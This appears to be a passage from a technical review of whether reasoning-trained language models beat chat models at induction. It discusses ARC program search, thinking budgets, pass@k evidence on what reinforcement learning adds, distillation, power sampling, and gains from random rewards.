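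The budgets were far from equal, however. If each program and the reasoning before it take 500 tokens, 2,048 programs take about a million, while o1 used 22,000. Greenblatt's accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of programs doubled. ARC Prize estimates that beating the benchmark this way would take over 100 million programs per puzzle. It adds that brute-force search without any AI can solve at least half of the puzzles, so a score near 50% is weak evidence of a model's skill at induction.

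Later systems used earlier attempts to guide the search. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes how Jeremy Berman reached 53.6% by testing the model's programs and building new prompts from the best ones. *Learning program synthesis with self-improving language models* (2025) describes SOAR, which reached 52% on the public test puzzles with open models. SOAR generates about 3,000 programs per puzzle, refines them into 3,000 more, and takes a vote among the results. It also fine-tunes its models on their own earlier searches, so its score reflects training as well as computation at answer time.

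Some reasoning-trained systems also combine long thinking with many attempts. When ARC Prize tested the o3 preview, it had to set a number of samples as well as an effort level. The preview's high scores on ARC-AGI-1 therefore came partly from parallel attempts.

### When the examples can't pick the rule

Program search works less well when several rules fit all the examples. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) explains that if a checker accepts some wrong answers, drawing more samples produces more of them along with the right ones. Suppose 1% of a model's programs express the intended rule and 3% express another rule that fits the examples equally well. Out of 100 programs, about one right program and three wrong ones pass the check. Out of 10,000, about 100 right and 300 wrong ones pass, and a vote among them picks the wrong rule.

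This is less of a problem for ARC puzzles, because a program has to reproduce whole grids exactly and few wrong programs will do so by luck. It is much worse for the ambiguous chess transcripts in Jin and colleagues' study, where a solver needs more examples or a good sense of which rule the puzzle's author had in mind, and more computation provides neither. Program search also requires rules that can be written as programs, which is easy for "all three numbers are prime" but not for the category "animal" in *FALSIFYBENCH*.

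In a rule-discovery game, the player also has to produce most of the evidence by running tests. A chat model could still sample 20 candidate rules before each turn, discard those that contradict earlier answers, and choose a test on which the rest disagree. If every test split the remaining rules in half, five tests would be enough to single out one of the 20. But each test depends on the answer to the one before, like the lookups in the path puzzle, so sampling more rules can improve a turn but can't replace it. The candidates must also include the true rule, and in the 2-4-6 task all 20 could be wrong because the first examples suggest rules that are too narrow.

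### Does longer thinking keep helping?

Longer thinking usually has diminishing returns. On ARC-AGI-1, for instance, most of o1's gain came between low and medium effort. Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*, found that voting and self-reflection improved accuracy more than simply raising the limit on thinking. On commonsense questions, even the initial gain can be small. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that thinking added 3.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered scores in several categories.

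*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports that accuracy fell in some cases when researchers repeatedly told reasoning-trained models to keep thinking after they had finished. Spending the same 16,000 tokens on parallel attempts gave about 22% higher accuracy. Telling a model to continue is a harsher test than using an effort setting, because the model has already reached an answer and has little left to do except reconsider it.

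Zhao and colleagues measured where GPT-OSS-20B's wrong answers to factual questions first appeared in its thinking. On average, they appeared 46% of the way through at low effort and 17% at high effort. The researchers describe this as the wrong answer coming earlier, but high-effort thinking was more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably came after about three times as many tokens. At high effort, over four fifths of the thinking came after the wrong answer first appeared, and it often repeated that answer.

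Wang and colleagues also found that when a reasoning-trained model answered the same hard mathematics problem 100 times, its shorter answers were more often right. Differences in difficulty can't explain this. But an attempt that goes wrong early may run long because the model keeps trying to repair it. A shorter length limit would then cut off the repair without preventing the mistake.

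## How much of the gap comes from reasoning training itself?

Reasoning training probably accounts for a large part of the gap, mostly because it makes a model reliable at reasoning it could already do sometimes. It also seems to let models solve some problems they couldn't solve before, especially when the training includes worked solutions from a stronger model or concentrates on hard problems. Nearly all of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming, so applying it to induction takes some guesswork.

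### Separating training from thinking

To separate the two, researchers would need a chat model and a reasoning-trained sibling, and would have to test each with and without long thinking. Suppose the four tests gave these scores on a set of induction problems (the numbers are invented):

| | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 35% | 45% |
| Reasoning-trained sibling | 40% | 68% |

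A reasoning-trained model that thinks scores 33 points higher than a chat model that answers directly. Training alone accounts for 5 of those points, the difference when neither model thinks. Thinking alone accounts for 10, the chat model's gain when it thinks. The remaining 18 points appear only when training and thinking are combined.

Running only two of the four tests could lead to very different conclusions, depending on which two were run. Reasoning training would seem to add 5 points if both models answered directly and 23 if both thought at length. Thinking at length would seem to add 10 points in the chat model and 28 in the reasoning-trained model.

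Real models don't fit the table neatly. Small chat models stop improving after a few hundred tokens, so telling one to think for longer may not produce thinking like a reasoning-trained model's. Switching thinking off is also unreliable, since GPT-6 Astra may reason in its visible notes at effort "none". Ma and colleagues came close to filling the table by having a reasoning-trained Qwen model skip its thinking phase. The model still comfortably beat Qwen's chat model on several tests, which suggests that the training has a sizeable effect, although it did write out its solutions.

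### What real comparisons leave uncontrolled

Most published comparisons differ from this design in several ways at once:

| Uncontrolled difference | Example | Likely effect on the measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's reasoning against DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion | Too small |
| Base model | o3 against GPT-4o | Unknown |
| Mid-training data | Models from different companies | Unknown |
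| Exposure to similar puzzles | The o3 preview, trained on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | Too large |
| Prompts and settings | A step-by-step prompt for the chat models only | Depends on the prompt |
| Output caps | A limit of 2,048 tokens on questions about beliefs | Too small |

Even closely related models can be tested under different settings. Ozeki and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for their chat models, so those models always picked the most likely next token, but left the reasoning-trained models at their default settings. Each choice is normal practice for that kind of model, but the settings could account for some of the difference in scores.

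Prompts can also make training look more effective than it was. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), a study of contaminated tests, found that Qwen base models scored sharply lower with Qwen's official chat template, the standard text placed around a user's request. If researchers use the template both to measure a base model and then to train it, part of the improvement comes from the model learning the format.

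In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied the same reinforcement learning to saved versions of OLMo models from different points in pretraining and mid-training, the stage after general pretraining when developers add more mathematics, code and question answering. Two versions that both started at 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs. So models with the same starting score can respond very differently to the same reasoning training, and someone comparing the finished models would wrongly credit the whole difference to that training.

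### Solving more problems, or solving them more often

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes existing ones reliable. They usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Averaged over a set of problems, pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k for a large k is roughly the share of problems the model can solve at all.

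Reasoning training can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 50% of its attempts and problem B in 2%, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0%. Average accuracy rises from 26% to 47.5%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only A.

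Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a test of mathematics and science, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. In one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

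With so many attempts, a model could reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models had solved. The base model produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K, a set of word problems, and for five of six on AIME 2024, leaving out an ambiguous case.

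The programming results are harder to explain by luck, because a program has to pass a set of tests. They also come closer to comparing chat models with reasoning-trained models. In one of them, training started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, a chat model rather than a raw base model, and the pattern was the same.

Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that all the reasoning of the trained models was already present in the base models. Their evidence is weaker here. They measured how likely a base model was to produce the trained model's answers and found that these were among the answers it tends to write, but they tested only two AIME problems, with 16 answers from each model. The base model could also solve almost all, but not all, of the AIME 2024 problems that the trained model could solve.

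Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's written reasoning, had a different effect. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's reasoning beat its base model no matter how many attempts each was given. Many reasoning-trained models, including R1 and Olmo 3 Think, also learned from written examples of reasoning, so their training as a whole could add new abilities even if the reinforcement learning didn't.

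### Evidence of new ability

A fall in pass@256 doesn't prove that a model learned nothing new, because losses on some problems can hide gains on others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain why losses are likely in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. Training typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the model's chance of success on each attempt is probably around one in eight or higher, so pass@256 is already practically 100%. More training on that problem can't raise it much, but can make the model's attempts more alike and so reduce its chances on other problems.

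In Chen and colleagues' training run, most of the benefit came early. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, average accuracy on two hard mathematics tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number that it could solve before.

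The base model may already have been able to solve some of those newly solved problems. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Better evidence comes from training only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, which raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder tests.

DeepSeek's formula learns nothing when every attempt fails. Chen and colleagues instead gave every wrong attempt a fixed score of −1, so training made those attempts less likely and left more room for others. They then built a method that gives most weight to these problems:

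| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2025 | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| Training weighted towards unsolved problems | 9.9% | 63.3% |

On AIME, the method's lead over the base model at 256 attempts is only three problems out of 30. It only matched the base model's pass@256 on OlympiadBench and gained less than half a point on two other tests. So it mostly prevented losses, and AIME is the only test where it clearly increased the range of problems the model could solve.

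Adding a small number of solutions from a stronger model had a larger effect. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models in three rounds. In each round, they fine-tuned each model on a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems it had solved very rarely or never, then used ordinary reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, while reinforcement learning without the solutions lowered it by 0.5 points. The solutions contained ideas that the weaker models may have lacked, so this is further evidence for distillation. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone can produce such ideas.

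Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, try to reconcile the conflicting results. They trained the chat model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on different selections of mathematics problems. On OlympiadBench, its pass@128 was 68.8% before training, 69.9% after training on hard problems, 67.9% after training on all the problems, and 66.4% after training on easy ones. The gain from hard problems is small, and even training on hard problems slightly lowered pass@128 on Minerva.

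When training on the hard problems lasted four times as long, overall pass@128 fell, but it rose steadily on the problems that the model had never solved before training. The model was learning to solve hard problems while forgetting how to solve easier ones, so the gain didn't show in the overall score.

If this is right, the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how familiar the task is. A model already solves many mathematics problems, so training can make it forget how to solve some of them. On an unfamiliar task where it nearly always fails, almost any change is an improvement. Nguyen and colleagues use this to explain why ProRL (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) found that much longer reinforcement learning widened the range of synthetic reasoning problems a model could solve. They also cite a 2026 study by Sun, Cao and colleagues in which models developed new strategies on extremely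 hard tasks. Rule-discovery games are probably closer to these unfamiliar tasks than to school mathematics, so reinforcement learning on them might add more than Yue and colleagues' results suggest.

Whether an ability counts as new depends partly on how "new" is defined. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with enough attempts it would write any correct solution, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. If training raises the chance of solving a problem from one in ten million to one in ten, calling that ability "already present" is technically defensible but not very useful.

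### How far a base model gets without the training

If reinforcement learning only makes good answers more likely, a better way of choosing answers from the base model should have much the same effect. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with power sampling. A base model gives each complete answer x a probability p(x). Power sampling tries to draw answers in proportion to

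p(x)^α, with α = 4

Suppose a model can write only three answers, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. Raising each probability to the fourth power and rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives about 61%, 19% and 19%, so the most likely answer becomes even more likely.

Lowering the temperature looks similar to power sampling but works on one token at a time. If the two weaker answers begin with the same word, that word has a 60% chance of coming first. Sharpening only the choice of first word raises this to 84%, which steers the model away from its most likely answer. Power sampling avoids this because it takes whole answers into account.

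Calculating the probability of every possible answer is impossible, so the method repeatedly revises a single answer. The model writes a block of 192 tokens, then goes back to a random point and writes a new continuation from there. The method keeps or rejects the new version based largely on the probabilities the model assigns to the two versions. It repeats this revision step ten times before moving on to the next block. The method doesn't use a program to check answers or change the model's weights.

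| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling recovered 87% of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH-500. Lowering the temperature alone recovered 67%, so a large part of the apparent benefit of training comes from choosing words less randomly. Karan and Du estimate that power sampling generates nearly nine times as many tokens as an ordinary answer. Later versions try to be more efficient. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) rewrites mainly where the model is uncertain, and *Power-SMC* (2026) works on many candidate answers in parallel.

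The method works less well on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on AIME problems with up to 8,192 tokens per answer. For Qwen3-4B it did no better than always taking the most likely next token, and for Qwen3-8B it did worse. It also raised the share of answers that got stuck repeating themselves, from 6.7% with ordinary sampling to 13.1%. Long answers give the rewriting procedure more to get right, so a better procedure might do better. But so far, making the base model's likely answers even more likely doesn't explain what reinforcement learning achieves on contest problems.

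### A small number of decisions

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the token choices that do matter. They let the base model write each answer, but wherever its most likely next token differed from the trained model's, they used the trained model's token instead. This happened at about 4% of positions.

| Method on 120 AIME problems (Qwen3-4B) | Accuracy on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
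| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same opening, base model's most likely token at the points of disagreement | 14.7% |
| Trained model's token at the points of disagreement | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

Borrowing 4% of the tokens recovered about 90% of the gain, and a single opening word recovered about a third. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce the benefit of the later choices. Similarly, Nyandwi and colleagues found evidence that such habits alone don't explain thinking models' accuracy. Their thinking models also didn't plan noticeably more than chat models on the mathematics and knowledge tests.

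The answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so borrowing four percent of them meant that the base model got help about 250 times per answer. Each borrowed token also changed everything that followed. The answers became almost twice as long as the base model's own, and nearly as long as the trained model's. The experiment shows that the base model can carry out most steps of a good solution if something else chooses the direction, but not that it could make those choices itself.

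Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by changing a base model's internal activity instead of its words. They sorted the sentences in thinking models' reasoning into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each type, they found a direction in the base model's internal activity that pushes the model towards that kind of step. The base model then wrote the answer, and where it disagreed with a thinking model, the thinking model determined which direction to apply.

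This method recovered about 76% of the gap between the base model and the thinking model in four models trained by reinforcement learning, but 11% in four distilled models. Pushing in random directions made the base model worse, and pushing towards a randomly chosen type of step recovered 20% to 28%, so both the directions and the choice among them mattered. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation teaches new ones. They acknowledge that the low figure for distilled models could instead mean that their method failed to find the right directions.

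The internal changes measured by Nguyen and colleagues support this distinction. They predicted each trained model's outputs by assuming that outputs change in proportion to the model's weights, which works only if training hardly alters its internal features. The prediction error was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four models trained by reinforcement learning, and about 13 and 18 for two models fine-tuned on examples. These were publicly released models, so the amount of training wasn't matched. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also reports that reinforcement learning changed models' outputs but not their internal representations of arithmetic errors.

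All these percentages use a base model as the starting point, and a base model is further behind a reasoning-trained model than a chat model is. In Venhoff and colleagues' tests, the base version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5% on GSM8K and its reasoning-trained version scored 97.2%. Kurtulush measured 93.8% for the chat version when it wrote out its steps. The prompts and token limits differed, but ordinary chat training evidently achieves most of that improvement too. A study that credits reasoning training with the whole improvement over the base model will therefore exaggerate its share of the gap between chat and reasoning-trained models.

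### Gains from random rewards

Some models improve even when the rewards during training don't depend on whether an answer is right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of flawed rewards, describes the best-known case, in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. If random rewards can produce most of the gain, a higher score after training is weak evidence that the model learned to reason from being rewarded for correct answers.

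The effect depends on the model and the benchmark. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen model's gain largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer contest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also reports that the chat version of the same Qwen model gained very little from the training that greatly helped the base version.

One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could fill in the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama 3.1 8B could do so for 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) finds signs of memorisation in the MATH-500 questions that went from wrong to right after such training, but not in those from the newer LiveMathBench, where accuracy improved only slightly.

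Another explanation is clipping, a safeguard that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, but one at 90% can rise to 100%. Updates from random rewards may then fail to cancel out, and the model drifts towards whatever it already does most, which for this Qwen model includes reasoning in the style of computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's output is.

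Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because Mao and colleagues found gains on newly generated problems. They compared an OLMo 2 model at the end of pretraining, when it had seen 3.9 trillion tokens, with the same model after five billion more tokens of mid-training. They trained both versions on the same attempts with the same random rewards. When the earlier version had written the attempts, the later version gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6. When the later version had written them, the gains were 13.7 and 2.9 points respectively.

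Mid-training had apparently given the model skills that almost any further training could bring out. In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. The best run still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%.

However, the largest gains come from the best of 16 or 32 runs, and the average gains were much smaller. Choosing the best run also requires the correct answers, so a developer with only random rewards couldn't reliably get these results. Random rewards are most useful as a control. If training with real rewards doesn't clearly beat training with random ones, the gain probably came from the starting model.

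### Does the training carry over to induction?

None of these experiments trains a model on hidden rules, and training on mathematics doesn't carry over equally well to everything else. Karan and Du found that reinforcement learning on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's programming score from 32.9% to 53.7%. But the original model reached 51.2% when sampled at a lower temperature, so only 2.5 points of the gain clearly required the training. The same training lowered the programming score of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini from 21.3% to 13.4%.

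*Failing to Falsify* comes closest to training on induction, with its fine-tuning on recorded play. The fine-tuning showed that a habit of testing can carry over to new rules, but the game stayed the same, and the training used selected examples, not reinforcement learning.

If reinforcement learning mostly improves reliability, it could still help a lot with multi-step induction. In the extreme case where a task requires ten good decisions in a row, a model that gets each one right 80% of the time will complete the task in 11% of its attempts, while a model that gets each one right 95% of the time will complete it in 60%. A model playing a rule-discovery game also can't make up for unreliability by trying 256 times.

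Reasoning training could also hurt induction by making a model's answers less varied. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that training can eliminate the rare correct answers that repeated attempts and search depend on. In induction, the rare correct answer may be an unusual hypothesis. A model that proposes the same obvious rule every time gains little from being asked for 20 candidates. Counting how many different rules a model proposes for the same examples before and after its reinforcement learning could measure this loss of variety.

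Olmo 3 is the best model for testing how much of the gap comes from reasoning training, because its training data and intermediate versions are open. Researchers could search the data for games like Wason's, then run each version through the same game with the same prompt and several limits on thinking. To test transfer, they could train one copy to infer string-rewriting rules, where a program can check the answers, and another on the same amount of mathematics. If the first copy then found more hidden rules in the number game, training on induction would have taught it something that training on mathematics had not. A third copy, trained on string-rewriting with random rewards, would show how much of the improvement came from abilities the base model already had.
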